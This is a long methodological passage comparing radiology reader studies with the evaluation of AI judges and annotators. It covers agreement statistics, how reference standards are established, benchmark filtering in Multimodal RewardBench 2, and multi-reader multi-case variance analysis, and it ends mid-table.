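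A reader's rate of self-contradiction is useful because measuring it requires no reference standard. Two conflicting readings of the same film can't both be right, so a reader who reads every film twice and contradicts herself on 20% of them must be wrong in at least 10% of her readings. In 2010, three specialists in abdominal imaging read 90 CT examinations and later reread their own and one another's without seeing the earlier reports. They differed from their colleagues on 26% and from themselves on 32%. A developer can get the same kind of minimum error rate for a model judge by having it judge every item twice.

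The spread is similar in mammography. In *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms*, 28 radiologists read the same 200 mammograms, 30 of them from women with cancer. Their sensitivity ranged from 63% to 97% and their specificity from 34% to 85%.

Some of that spread is luck. With only 30 cancers, the highest and lowest sensitivities among 28 equally good readers could easily differ by 25 points, which is most of the observed 34. Chance would account for only about 15 of the 51 points in specificity. The seven radiologists who didn't routinely read mammograms caught almost the same share of cancers as the other 21 (84% versus 85%), but they raised more false alarms, with a specificity of 56% versus 66%.

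A much larger study, *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers*, covers more than 400,000 women in the English screening programme. Two readers independently decided whether to recall each woman for more tests. They agreed less often about women who had cancer than about women who didn't, but Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, was higher for the women with cancer.

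### Measuring agreement

Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. Cohen's kappa adjusts it for the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the two would agree if each kept their own overall rate of objecting but objected to answers at random. These invented counts show two raters judging two sets of 100 AI answers:

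| | Errors common | Errors rare |
|---|---|---|
| Both object | 45 | 5 |
| Only the first rater objects | 5 | 5 |
| Only the second rater objects | 5 | 5 |
| Both pass | 45 | 85 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Chance agreement | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the second set, both raters pass nearly every answer, so they would agree on 82 answers by chance. Kappa measures only their agreement beyond those 82.

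The lower kappa reflects a real difference in how often the raters object together. When the first rater objects, the second also objects 90% of the time in the first set but only half the time in the second. Comparing kappas can mislead when the sets have very different error rates, as in the English data, where few of the women without cancer had anything to recall them for.

The English study also used two alternatives that depend less on how rare the errors are. PABAK, which fixes chance agreement at 50% when there are two possible verdicts, gives 0.80 for both sets. Gwet's AC gives 0.80 and 0.88, so by that measure the second pair of raters is more consistent. If errors are rare, reporting agreement on objections and on passes separately seems more informative. In the second set, these are 50% and 94%.

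Krippendorff's alpha compares disagreements instead of agreements:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha works for any number of raters, tolerates missing ratings, and can count a three-point gap on a scale as worse than a one-point gap. In *KnowVis* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five people checked 288 factual statements about AI-generated images, such as whether a gate had the features of a traditional Japanese shrine gate. All five agreed on 238 statements, split four to one on 29, and split three to two on 21. Two annotators picked at random would therefore disagree 8.4% of the time. About 23% of votes were "fail", so if the votes were randomly reassigned, two annotators would disagree 36% of the time. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.084/0.36, or 0.77.

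None of these measures shows whether the raters are right. Suppose two raters judge 100 answers, ten of them flawed, and give identical verdicts:

| | Flawed answers | Sound answers |
|---|---|---|
| Both object | 2 | 8 |
| Both pass | 8 | 82 |

Percent agreement is 100% and kappa is 1, but both raters missed eight of the ten flawed answers. Two copies of the same model judge, run without randomness, would always agree this way, even when they are wrong.

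### How radiologists establish the truth

Radiologists therefore look for evidence from outside the reading. A biopsy comes closest to a direct answer, but doctors rarely biopsy women whose mammograms look normal. Suppose 100 women in a screening programme have cancer and the reader recalls 80 of them. If only recalled women have biopsies, the investigator learns of 80 cancers, and the reader appears to have caught them all. Statisticians call this verification bias. A developer who checks only answers that a model judge flagged makes the same mistake, because the developer never finds the errors the judge missed.

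Follow-up can reveal those misses. *Screening mammography*, a Danish study of 54,808 screens from 2012 and 2013, also counted cancers found after a negative result. Of 578 cancers, the first reader caught 66% and the second 62%. Their consensus decisions caught 72% and missed the other 162.

Some of those 162 cancers may have been invisible or absent on the day of the screen, so judging readers by follow-up can penalize them for missing cancers they could not have seen. Follow-up that is too short creates the opposite bias, because slow-growing cancers are counted as healthy tissue. The ultrasound study by Kwon and colleagues could have this problem, since it relied on follow-up for many of its benign lesions.

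A panel of experts is the usual fallback when neither is available, or when the question is what the image shows and not what the patient has. Panel members can share a blind spot, and those who discuss cases may defer to the most senior person. Scoring against a panel also penalizes a rater for being right where the panel is wrong. In the Danish figures, if the two readers' consensus had been the reference standard, the 162 missed cancers would have counted as normal, and a new reader or program that found them would have been marked down for 162 false alarms.

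### Establishing the truth about an AI answer

Investigators who study raters can plant errors, which radiologists can do only with simulated lesions. If an investigator changes a correct "blue" to "red" in a description, that claim is known to be false. Someone still has to check the other claims, because if the original description also gave the wrong time on a clock, a rater who noticed would be scored as raising a false alarm. Planted errors may also be easier or harder to spot than the ones models make unprompted.

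Another approach is to start from **known image content** by generating each image from a description. *CROC* (Leiter, Asano and colleagues, 2025) used contrasting prompts, such as a white sheep and a blue sheep, and treated each prompt as the correct description of its image. But image generators don't always follow their prompts. For eight difficult categories, including counting and body parts, one person checked 56,000 images in about 25 hours and kept only 42% of them, so relying on the prompts alone would have mislabeled most of these images.

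Leiter and colleagues avoided part of the problem by leaving unwanted objects out of their prompts. To get an image of a person and no car, they asked for a person and didn't mention cars, because image generators handle "no" badly.

After the filtering, three annotators reached an alpha of 0.957 on 480 comparisons. On unfiltered images from a broader collection, the median alpha for paid online workers was 0.40, and in one of the 26 batches it was slightly below zero. Three in-house annotators reached 0.60 on a subset. Filtering probably explains part of the difference, but the tasks also differed. The online workers scored how well the best of five images matched a prompt that could be very long, while the annotators of the filtered set only had to tell matching pairs from mismatched ones.

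For ordinary photographs and unedited answers, people have to decide what is true. An **expert panel** can zoom in, look things up and perhaps ask the photographer. A **majority vote** of ordinary annotators is cheaper, and it works well when their mistakes are independent and fairly uncommon. If each of three annotators is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 90% of the time. But voting makes the labels worse on items that mislead most annotators, which is where raters most need checking. If a clock face is so confusing that each annotator reads it correctly only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 35% of the time.

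Planted errors checked by a small panel look like the best way to measure how many errors raters catch. Majority votes are the weakest way to do this, but they are the natural choice for measuring what most people prefer.

### Facts and preferences

The first of the four premises was that someone can establish, independently of the rater under test, that a claim about an image is false. This clearly holds for the kettle example, but not for whether a description should be chatty or brisk, because no test comparable to a biopsy could show that people who prefer brisk descriptions are mistaken.

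Treating such a preference as a fact produces odd results. Suppose 60% of people prefer the chatty version. The majority of three annotators will pick it 65% of the time, so a second team of three might well reverse the label. Another person who chooses honestly by their own taste will match the label only 53% of the time, which is barely better than chance by the usual scoring, even though nobody has made an error.

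A critic could say that raters don't agree much more about facts than about preferences. The five annotators in *KnowVis* split three to two on 7% of statements that were supposed to be factual. Their alpha of 0.77 is only a little above the 0.72 that Yu and colleagues report for ratings of image quality, aesthetics and overall satisfaction, although the two figures come from different scales. Readers of the kitchen answer could also disagree about whether cream cupboards are white, or whether a table slightly to the left is still in the middle of the room. If most disagreement about images comes from loose words like these, scoring raters against a single truth would penalise reasonable readings.

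That is a serious objection to carelessly written items, but not to the premise itself. An investigator can decide in advance that cream counts as white, or drop the claim. A sharper copy of the photograph could settle a dispute over the clock, but not one over whether brisk is better than chatty. Even with more evidence, though, people may still disagree. When Eldesokey and colleagues gave annotators reference photographs, "unsure" answers almost disappeared, but agreement improved only modestly.

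So the premise holds for clearly worded claims that the image can confirm or refute. A study should also report how many claims it dropped as unclear, because removing borderline claims makes the raters look better.

Many rating tasks mix factual accuracy with preference by asking which answer is better overall. Yu and colleagues separate them. In their instructions, a factual error lowers an image's quality score only if the image also has a visible defect, but it can lower overall satisfaction. Someone collecting preferences about written answers could likewise ask raters to identify false claims before choosing the answer they prefer.

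### How Multimodal RewardBench 2 chose its pairs

Multimodal RewardBench 2 has 1,000 pairs of responses for each of four tasks: making an image from text, editing an image, producing text and images together, and reasoning about images. Hu and colleagues report agreement above 90% for people and an average accuracy of 76.3% for the best model they tested, Gemini 3 Pro. Much of this gap between people and models may come from how they selected the pairs.

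For the first three tasks, the selection worked like this:

1. Nine model judges compared each pair twice, once in each order. The team discarded a pair if at least 90% of the verdicts agreed.
2. Three paid annotators rated each of the remaining 5,900 pairs on a seven-point scale.
3. The team dropped pairs whose ratings were more than four points apart, whose average was close to the middle, or whose majority verdict was a tie.

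About half of the 5,900 pairs survived. On those, the annotators agreed 95.6% of the time, not counting ties.

The last step removes pairs that people disagreed about, and the 95.6% comes from the same people's ratings of the remaining pairs. This can inflate agreement considerably. In an invented example, 95% of people would make the same choice on half the pairs and only 60% on the other half, so two random people agree 71% of the time. If only the pairs on which three annotators are unanimous are kept, those three agree on 100% of them, but two new people would agree on only 81%. Hu and colleagues' filter is milder, so the inflation should be smaller, but the filter still raises the agreement figure.

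The first step lowers the models' scores because it removes pairs that nearly every judge finds easy. People would presumably have found many of those pairs easy too. Together, the two steps widen the gap between models and people, because they remove the easiest pairs for models and the hardest pairs for people. Hu and colleagues had good reasons for both steps, since easy pairs don't help to rank judges and contested pairs don't have reliable labels.

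The team discarded the easy pairs before any person saw them, so nobody knows how often the nine judges were unanimous and wrong. The benchmark would under-represent a flaw that almost all model judges share, such as a bias toward glossy images.

The reasoning task included a pair of responses only if the preferred one had a correct answer and reasoning that all three annotators found free of major errors. The rejected response had to have either a wrong answer or reasoning that all three considered badly flawed. Wrong answers were identified using an answer key, which is more reliable than a vote among annotators.

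### What "human level" means on a filtered benchmark

The human and model figures are also calculated differently. The 95.6% measures how well annotators agree with one another, excluding ties. A model's accuracy measures how often it matches the label, and because no label is a tie, a model that answers "tie" is marked wrong. For a fair comparison, new annotators would have to judge the finished set under the same rules as the models.

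Whether a model scores above or below "human level" can depend on the benchmark. In *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2026), which tests judgments of AI-generated images, Gemini 3 Pro scored about 84%, while individual people scored between 68% and 73%. The same model is well below human level on another benchmark.

Keeping only clear-cut items can also inflate models' scores. *RubricRM* (2026) describes a judge that writes its own scoring criteria before comparing two images. To test it, three experts relabelled GenAI-Bench, an older collection of preferences between generated images, and the team kept only the pairs on which all three agreed with the original label. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 64.2% on the original set to 74.2% on the filtered one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's rose from 73.9% to 84.8%. Some of the gain comes from removing wrong labels and mismatched images, and some presumably from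 removing pairs on which reasonable people differ. The two scores alone don't show how much each contributed.

A filtered benchmark can still rank judges, but only on clear-cut pairs. Contested pairs made up a large part of what Hu and colleagues collected, and they may be just as common in a developer's own data.

### The latest scores

The most recent results, including those in *RubricRM* (August 2026) and *Think Before You Score* (September 2026), mainly cover the first two tasks. *Think Before You Score* trains a reward model called TRM to list what it should check before it scores an image.

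| Judge | Reported by | Text to image | Image editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | Hu and colleagues | 74.4% | 74.9% |
| GPT-5 | Hu and colleagues | 70.5% | 73.8% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | *RubricRM* | 72.7% | 73.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | *RubricRM* | 70.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | *RubricRM* | 67.5% | 68.5% |
| RubricRM (9B versions) | *RubricRM* | 72.0% | 75.4% |
| TRM (9B) | *Think Before You Score* | 67.9% | 58.2% |

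Wizwand, a site that collects benchmark results, lists higher scores for text to image. Its page *Human Preference Agreement on MM-RewardBench2 T2I* lists 78.9% in May 2026 for Gemini 3.1 Pro combined with a method called ARR, and its *MMRB* page gives a best score of 80.2% without naming the method. The judge that Kumar and colleagues trained scores slightly higher than Gemini 3 Pro on average across all four tasks. All the models in the table predate the strongest ones available in December 2026.

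Small differences in the table mean little, because with 1,000 pairs a score near 75% has a margin of error of almost 3 points either way. RubricRM's lead over Gemini 3 Pro in editing is five pairs. On the reasoning task, reward models that output a single number are by convention tested only on the pairs with text-only responses. Li and colleagues count 350 such pairs, which widens the margin to about 5 points.

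Differences in method can matter more than differences between models. Qwen3.5-9B scores 64.4% on editing in *RubricRM* and 51.4% in *Think Before You Score*, a gap larger than any between the big general-purpose models in the table. *Think Before You Score* also reports 30.9% for the same model when it scores each image separately. Random guessing would get 50%, so ties probably count as errors there, which may also lower TRM's 58.2%.

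*RubricRM* also lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 74.4% and 74.9%. These exactly match Hu and colleagues' figures for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro, so they may not be new measurements. Wizwand lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 75.1% on text to image.

### A dataset that reports its disagreements

*KnowVis* reports how closely annotators' raw scores agreed. Three annotators scored each image from 1 to 5 for quality, aesthetics and overall satisfaction, without seeing one another's scores. All three gave the same score 57% of the time. The highest and lowest scores differed by one point in 30% of cases and by two or more in the other 13%.

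Yu and colleagues sent only that last group for review and calculated their alpha of 0.72 from the original scores. If they had dropped the disputed ratings, the unanimous share would have risen from 57% to 65% without any annotator changing their mind.

Even these figures may be slightly too high. The annotators could see a model judge's findings about each image while scoring it, which may have shifted all three annotators' scores in the same direction. They had also trained together and passed a qualification test, so untrained raters would probably disagree more.

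## Multi-reader multi-case analysis: will a result hold for new raters and new items?

Suppose five annotators judge 200 AI answers about photographs, half of them flawed. Each annotator judges every answer twice, once in the developer's current interface and once in a new one that shows the photograph larger. Their average AUC rises from 0.800 to 0.845. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

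The developer wants to know whether the new interface would also help other annotators judging other answers. Multi-reader multi-case analysis gives a single standard error that accounts for chance variation in both which raters took part and which answers they saw.

### Why 2,000 ratings are not 2,000 observations

If five annotators each rate 200 answers in each of two interfaces, they produce 2,000 ratings. A standard test would treat these ratings as independent, but many repeat the same information. If a photograph of a kettle on a hob is badly lit, all five annotators will struggle with the kettle. If one annotator always mixes up the hands of a clock, their ratings for another hundred photographs of clocks will mostly measure the same habit.

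Repeated ratings from the same model judge can overlap heavily. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) finds that ten ratings of an item by the same model provide only as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

Sharing items can also make a comparison more precise. *DBM method background* relays Robert Wagner's analogy of standing on shore and measuring the masts of two boats side by side in rough water. The masts rise and fall together with the waves, so the difference between their heights stays fairly steady. Similarly, a hard batch of photographs lowers an annotator's AUC in both interfaces but has much less effect on the difference between the two AUCs. An analysis that ignores the sharing can therefore make the result look more or less certain than it is.

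Statisticians usually handle overlapping data with a mixed model, which has a random effect for each rater and each item. Stephen Hillis, a statistician at the University of Iowa, points out that a conventional mixed model won't work for AUC, because each AUC describes a reader's whole set of cases rather than a single case. Right-or-wrong verdicts don't have this problem, and Kwon and colleagues used mixed models for sensitivity and specificity in their ultrasound study.

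### How radiologists solved the problem

In the early 1980s, investigators estimated the effect of case sampling by splitting their cases into a few small groups and calculating an AUC for each. The estimates were poor and depended on how the cases were split. Around 1985, one of Chakraborty's collaborators applied the method and got negative variances, which are impossible.

Dorfman, Berbaum and Metz published the first really successful method in 1992. It analyses the jackknife's case-level values, called pseudovalues:

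pseudovalue = c × (AUC with all cases) − (c − 1) × (AUC without this case)

Here c is the number of cases. If an annotator's AUC is 0.800 on all 200 answers and 0.801 when one answer is left out, that answer's pseudovalue is 160 − 159.399, or about 0.60. The value is low because including the answer lowers the AUC. An ordinary analysis of variance can then compare the pseudovalues by condition, reader and case. But that analysis assumes independent observations, and every pseudovalue depends on all the cases. According to Chakraborty, Hillis thinks the method works but lacks a firm statistical foundation.

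In 1995, Obuchowski and Rockette instead analysed the AUCs themselves (ten in the interface example) and modelled the correlations between their errors. Their original test was far too cautious. Chakraborty recalls in *Obuchowski Rockette (OR) Analysis*, another chapter of his textbook, that he ran it on 2,000 simulated studies in which the two conditions were equally good. A test at the 5% level should wrongly find a difference in about 100 of them, but this one found none. He told Hillis about the problem in about 2004, and Hillis fixed it with a new formula for the degrees of freedom.

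*A comparison of the Dorfman-Berbaum-Metz and Obuchowski-Rockette methods* (Hillis, Obuchowski and two colleagues, 2005) showed that the two methods' original test statistics have the same form. The University of Iowa now recommends the Obuchowski-Rockette method because its parameters are easier to interpret. Kwon and colleagues also used this method for their AUCs.

Brandon Gallas, who wrote the FDA tutorial on reader studies, published a more direct method in 2006. An AUC is an average over pairs, each with one flawed and one sound answer. Two pairs may share a rater, a flawed answer, a sound answer or some combination of these. Gallas's method measures how strongly the results are correlated for each kind of overlap and calculates the variance of the average from that. Software such as the University of Arizona's *OneShot MRMC* can then estimate how the variance depends on the numbers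 of raters and answers. The FDA's program, iMRMC, also uses the method, and *Lesion detection in digital breast tomosynthesis* reports an analysis done with it. The method applies only to AUCs calculated by counting pairs, so it can't handle the location-based scores.

### The Obuchowski–Rockette model

The model describes the AUC of rater j with interface i as a sum of five terms:

AUCᵢⱼ = μ + τᵢ + Rⱼ + (τR)ᵢⱼ + εᵢⱼ

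- μ is the overall average.
- τᵢ is the effect of the interface, which the study is trying to measure.
- Rⱼ is how much better or worse rater j is than the average rater, whichever interface they use. Its variance across raters is σ²_R.
- (τR)ᵢⱼ allows some raters to benefit more than others from the new interface. Its variance is σ²_TR.
- εᵢⱼ is measurement error, with variance σ²_e. It comes from the particular answers in the study and from the rater's own inconsistency.

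The errors in two AUCs are correlated because they come from the same answers. How strongly depends on what else the two AUCs have in common:

| | Same interface | Different interfaces |
|---|---|---|
| **Same rater** | σ²_e (the variance itself) | Cov1 |
| **Different raters** | Cov2 | Cov3 |

If the batch of answers happens to be easy, everyone's AUC is too high in both interfaces, which makes Cov3 positive. Cov1 is usually larger than Cov3 because a rater's strengths carry over between interfaces. For example, someone who cooks a lot may spot errors about kitchens in either one. Cov2 is larger than Cov3 if the new interface makes particular errors easier to spot for everyone who uses it.

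The standard error comes from looking at one rater's gain, meaning the new AUC minus the old one. The terms μ and Rⱼ drop out because they are the same in both interfaces, so it doesn't matter that some raters are better than others. The variance of the remaining gain is 2(σ²_TR + σ²_e − Cov1). Two raters' gains are also correlated with each other, with a covariance of 2(Cov2 − Cov3). Averaging the gains of r raters gives:

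variance of the difference in mean AUC = (2/r) [ σ²_TR + σ²_e − Cov1 + (r − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3) ]

A large Cov1 reduces the variance because the choice of answers shifts both of a rater's AUCs in the same direction, so much of the shift cancels when one is subtracted from the other. A large gap between Cov2 and Cov3 increases the variance because the raters' gains all rise or fall together with the choice of answers.

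### A worked comparison of two rating interfaces

In the example, let σ²_TR = 0.0004, σ²_e = 0.0012, Cov1 = 0.0006, Cov2 = 0.0005 and Cov3 = 0.0004. With five raters, the terms in the square brackets are:

0.0004 + 0.0012 − 0.0006 + 4 × 0.0001 = 0.0014

Multiplying by 2/5 gives 0.00056, and its square root, 0.0237, is the standard error. The difference of 0.045 is 1.90 standard errors.

This analysis treats the raters as random, meaning a sample from a larger group. The developer could instead treat them as fixed and draw conclusions only about these five people. Differences in how much each rater benefits then add no uncertainty, so σ²_TR drops out of the formula. The terms in brackets add up to 0.0010, the standard error falls to 0.020, and the ratio is 2.25.

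The random-rater ratio also has to pass a stricter test. Because the study has to estimate the variation from a few raters, the analyst compares the ratio with a t distribution, whose tails are fatter when there are fewer degrees of freedom. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, give a formula that for two conditions amounts to:

degrees of freedom = (r − 1) × (A / B)²

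A is the whole sum in square brackets, 0.0014. B is σ²_TR + σ²_e − Cov1 − (Cov2 − Cov3), which is 0.0009. The result is 4 × (0.0014/0.0009)², or about 9.7. A ratio then has to reach about 2.24 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 1.96 for fixed raters. A third option is to treat the raters as random and the answers as fixed:

| Would the result hold for... | Standard error | Ratio | Degrees of freedom | p-value |
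|---|---|---|---|---|
| New raters and new answers? | 0.0237 | 1.90 | 9.7 | 0.09 |
| The same raters and new answers? | 0.0200 | 2.25 | Unlimited | 0.02 |
| New raters and the same answers? | 0.0190 | 2.37 | 4 | 0.08 |

The last row uses an upper limit for the raters' own inconsistency because measuring it would require them to judge everything again. This row has the smallest standard error, but its result is still not statistically significant because, with four degrees of freedom, the ratio must reach 2.78.

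So the developer has fairly good evidence that the new interface helps these five annotators, but not that it would help annotators in general. This is because true gains vary from rater to rater, with a variance that Hillis and Schartz show is twice σ²_TR. If σ²_TR is 0.0004 and the average gain is 0.045, the middle 95% of raters would have true gains between −0.01 and 0.10. About one rater in 18 would do worse with the new interface.

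Hiring more raters would reduce the standard error only up to a point. It would fall to 0.0195 with ten raters and 0.0154 with fifty, but it would be 0.014 even with unlimited raters, because they would all be judging the same 200 answers. With five raters and unlimited answers, it would be about 0.013, because the raters benefit by different amounts.

When the two interfaces are almost the same, for instance if one just has a slightly larger font, Cov2 and Cov3 are nearly equal, and the estimate of Cov2 will fall below that of Cov3 about half the time. If it falls far enough below, the estimated variance of the difference becomes negative. Hillis (2023), in *Roe and Metz identical-test simulation model for validating multi-reader methods of analysis*, simulated studies of two identical conditions with three to ten readers. Without a safeguard, between 0.3% and 10.4% of the studies produced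 a negative variance estimate, with higher rates in the smaller studies.

The current Obuchowski–Rockette method avoids this by replacing a negative value of Cov2 − Cov3 with zero. In the same simulations, it wrongly found a difference about 4% to 6% of the time. For two conditions, Gallas's test statistic is the same as the Obuchowski–Rockette statistic without this safeguard, although the methods use different degrees of freedom. A developer testing small interface changes would be better off with the safeguarded version.

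### The same choice with real radiologists

The choice between treating readers as fixed or random can determine a study's conclusion. Five radiologists each read 114 patients' heart scans in two forms, a moving sequence and a set of still images, looking for a tear in the wall of the aorta. The data are the main example in *MRMCaov*, a free software package (Smith, Hillis and Pesce, 2023). The average AUC was 0.897 with the moving images and 0.941 with the still ones.

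The p-value for that difference is 0.051 with readers and cases both random, 0.019 with readers fixed, and 0.042 with cases fixed. All five radiologists did better with the still images, but one gained 0.100 while the other four gained between 0.018 and 0.047. The fixed-reader analysis includes that large gain without allowing for variation among readers. The random-reader analysis allows for the possibility that none of the next five radiologists would gain as much.

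Generalising to new readers therefore requires more cases. Hillis and Schartz calculate that a similar study with five readers would need 213 cases for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 if the readers are treated as random, and 126 if they are treated as fixed.

Smith and colleagues also relabel the cases to show how the software handles other designs. The same ratings give different results when the study is misdescribed. Labeling the cases as if each radiologist read different patients lowers the standard error from 0.021 to 0.015 and the p-value to 0.042, because the analysis then ignores that the radiologists' gains rise and fall together. Labeling them as if the two kinds of image came from different patients raises the standard error to 0.030 and the p-value to 0.15, because the analysis loses the benefit of comparing both kinds of image on the same patients.

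The p-value also depends on the accuracy measure. It is 0.051 for AUCs calculated by counting pairs, 0.13 with smooth ROC curves fitted to the same ratings, and 0.020 for sensitivity when scores of 3 or more out of 5 count as positive. An investigator who tries all three and reports the lowest p-value can find a significant result in a study that doesn't clearly have one, so investigators need to choose the measure in advance.

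Whether to treat readers as fixed or random depends on which readers the conclusion is meant to cover. Treating them as fixed is correct if a developer employs five permanent annotators and only wants to choose an interface for them, but not if the developer plans to recruit hundreds more. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, and preferably more, for any claim about readers in general, and a fixed-reader analysis when there are fewer. They also complain that published studies too often fail to say which population their conclusions cover. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026) calls for studies that use models as raters to specify this too.

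### Who judges what

The interface study is fully crossed, meaning that every rater judges every answer in both interfaces. That isn't always practical, because raters get tired and some may be trained on only one interface. The main alternatives divide the raters, the answers or both.

The table compares five ways to allocate 2,000 ratings, using the earlier invented values and σ²_R = 0.0010. We assume that halving the number of answers doubles the error variance and the covariances.

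| Design | Raters | Answers to check beforehand | Ratings per rater | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully crossed | 5 | 200 | 400 | 0.024 |
| Split-plot: two groups, each with 5 raters and 100 answers | 10 | 200 | 200 | 0.022 |
| Different answers for each rater | 5 | 1,000 | 400 | 0.020 |
| Different raters for each interface | 10 | 200 | 200 | 0.032 |
| Different answers for each interface | 5 | 400 | 400 | 0.038 |

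The last two designs are the least precise because either the people or the answers differ between interfaces. If different people use each interface, their differences in skill no longer cancel out. If each interface gets different answers, one batch may be easier. These designs make sense only when the developer has no choice. In radiology, for example, the radiation dose may prevent a patient from having both scans.

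Hillis and Schartz use the aorta data to compare the sizes of two study designs. To have the same chance of detecting a difference of 0.05, a crossed study needs 8 readers, 134 cases and 2,144 readings. A study with separate readers for each kind of image needs 20 readers, 135 cases and 2,700 readings.

Giving each rater different answers has the smallest standard error in the table, since no two raters share a hard photograph. But someone has to establish the truth about 1,000 answers instead of 200. The test also has only four degrees of freedom, so despite the smaller standard error, the p-value for the difference of 0.045 is about 0.09, the same as in the crossed design. The method is more useful with a larger group of readers. In *A multicenter study of artificial intelligence-aided software*, 16 readers divided up 480 prostate scans, so each read only 30, with and without the software.

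The split-plot design is a compromise that divides the raters and answers into groups, with each rater judging every answer in their group in both interfaces. In the example, it is slightly more precise than the crossed design for the same number of ratings and checked answers. It needs twice as many raters, but each does half as much work. Obuchowski, Gallas and Hillis, in *Multi-reader ROC studies with split-plot designs*, also found that the design can be efficient, and all three analysis methods they tested kept the false-positive rate at the intended level.

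Everyday rating work often has no study design. Items go to whoever is free, so one person may rate most of the answers from an older model while someone else rates the newer model's. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) illustrates the risk with reviewers' scores for recordings of an audio-visual AI agent. The fortnight in which a recording was made explained only 1.4% of the variation in scores, while the fortnight and the reviewer's identity together explained 16.2%. A change of reviewer could therefore easily look like a change in the agent.

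One reviewer scored the agent's response delays 1.40 standard deviations lower than a colleague did, but the two were only 0.13 apart on the structure of the conversation, so a single correction for strictness wouldn't have solved the problem. The two reviewers differed mainly on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all on whether the video had frozen. The paper's remedy is to give part of every batch to two raters and to have at least one of the same raters work on every batch. That overlap lets researchers separate a change in the raters from a change in the agent.

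### What happens when raters keep their identities

AI researchers rarely use the radiology methods, but Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) tested the main idea behind them in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They examined how much it matters whether an analysis treats a rater as the same person from one item to the next.

Their main dataset, DICES, contains 350 conversations with chatbots. All 123 raters judged the safety of every conversation, so the data are fully crossed, which is rare. Pandita and colleagues used these ratings to simulate many smaller studies in two ways. In one, they drew a single set of raters for all the conversations. In the other, they drew new raters for each conversation, as if nobody had rated more than one.

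Each simulated study compared two imaginary models. The first model's output was a fresh sample of the human ratings. The second's was a similar sample with 30% of the responses changed at random, which made it worse. The simulations tested how easily a study could detect the difference.

With 5,000 ratings and accuracy as the measure, the p-value was 0.045 when the analysis tracked which rater gave each rating and 0.019 when it didn't. Ignoring raters' identities made the evidence look stronger than it was. This makes sense because a rater who finds almost everything unsafe affects the majority verdict on many conversations. Drawing new raters each time averages out that rater's influence, which a real study with a fixed team can't do.

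Both p-values are below 0.05, so the conclusion is the same either way at the usual cutoff. The difference mattered more when only 20% of the second model's responses were changed. Accuracy then reached significance with 25,000 ratings if the analysis ignored rater identities, but with persistent raters it did not reach significance even with 50,000. Measures that use the full spread of ratings instead of the majority verdict did better. For example, the average difference between rating distributions reached significance with 2,500 ratings from persistent raters.

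A second dataset, of social media comments, came from a more typical crowdsourcing project in which the same few people rated all 20 comments in a batch. When the simulations kept those batches together, detecting the worse model by its accuracy took 2,500 ratings instead of 500.

The exact p-values warrant some caution because each is the lowest that Pandita and colleagues found after trying different numbers of raters per item, and a real study would have to choose that number beforehand. The imaginary models are also human ratings with noise added, and all the data are text. Running the same test on answers about images would require a dataset in which many people rate the same items and each rater has a permanent identifier. Public benchmarks often omit those identifiers, which is easy to fix.

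### Can crowd raters be a sample of anything?

Treating raters as random assumes that they come from a larger population. For radiologists that population is fairly clear, because they have licences and similar training, and they do the same job after the study as in it. Crowdworkers have much less in common. Who accepts a rating task depends on the pay, the time of day and what other work is available, so next month's group may be quite different. If nobody can describe the population, a standard error for generalising to it may seem meaningless.

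Radiology's own reader samples are less rigorous than this contrast suggests. *Multi-Reader Multi-Case Studies Using the Area under the Receiver Operator Characteristic Curve*, a review of 51 studies, found a median of six readers per study, and 11 of the studies didn't describe the readers' experience. The usual standard, according to *Exploration of Analysis Methods for Diagnostic Imaging Tests*, is that readers should be typical of the people who would read the test in practice. A developer can apply the same standard by defining its population of raters by how it recruits them. The result then covers people recruited through the same website, at the same pay, who passed the same qualifying test.

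The calculation still can't account for kinds of people who weren't in the study. If all five annotators are students in one city, σ²_TR measures only how much such students differ from one another. Retired teachers in another country might find the enlarged photograph more useful or more annoying than the students do. When a random-rater analysis is applied to a loosely defined crowd, its uncertainty estimate is therefore best read as a minimum.

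The difficulty of describing the annotator population is a reason to interpret the random-rater analysis cautiously, but not to replace it with the fixed-rater analysis, which leaves out σ²_TR. Differences between annotators still matter if a developer plans to use the interface with new ones.

Two checks don't require a precisely defined population. The first is to repeat the analysis with each rater left out in turn. *Too Late to Prune* (2026), a study of how teams use generative AI in creative work, did this with its four raters. Differences in how generously they scored the teams' proposals made up about half of all the variation in the ratings, but the main result stayed positive and significant whichever rater was left out. In the interface study, a gain that disappeared when one annotator was left out would be a clear warning. Passing this check is weaker evidence, since it shows only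 that no single person produced the result.

The second check is to recruit another group a month or two later, ideally through a different channel, and repeat the comparison. This costs more, but it directly tests whether the gain holds for new raters. If the budget allows only one group, the developer can still report the fixed-rater result, provided they make clear that it applies only to those five people.

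## What variance decomposition shows about label noise

If an annotator gives the kitchen answer 3 out of 5, some of that score reflects the answer and some reflects who scored it and on what day. Developers train models on such scores, so it helps to know how large each part is.

This variation differs from the variation in the interface study, where the Obuchowski–Rockette components describe how much an AUC would change if investigators repeated the whole study. Adding answers makes the AUC more stable but leaves each label as noisy as before. An annotator can also have a perfect AUC and produce poor labels. If she scores every answer one point too low, every label is wrong, but the answers stay in the right order.

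### Splitting a score into its sources

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues introduced in 1963 for educational and psychological tests, divides the variation in scores by source. Older test theory has one error term. As *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains, generalizability theory has a separate term for each part of the measurement that could have been different, such as the rater or the task.

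Suppose many annotators score many AI descriptions of photographs for accuracy. Each score is the overall average plus four deviations, whose variances here are invented:

| Source | Variance | Example |
|---|---|---|
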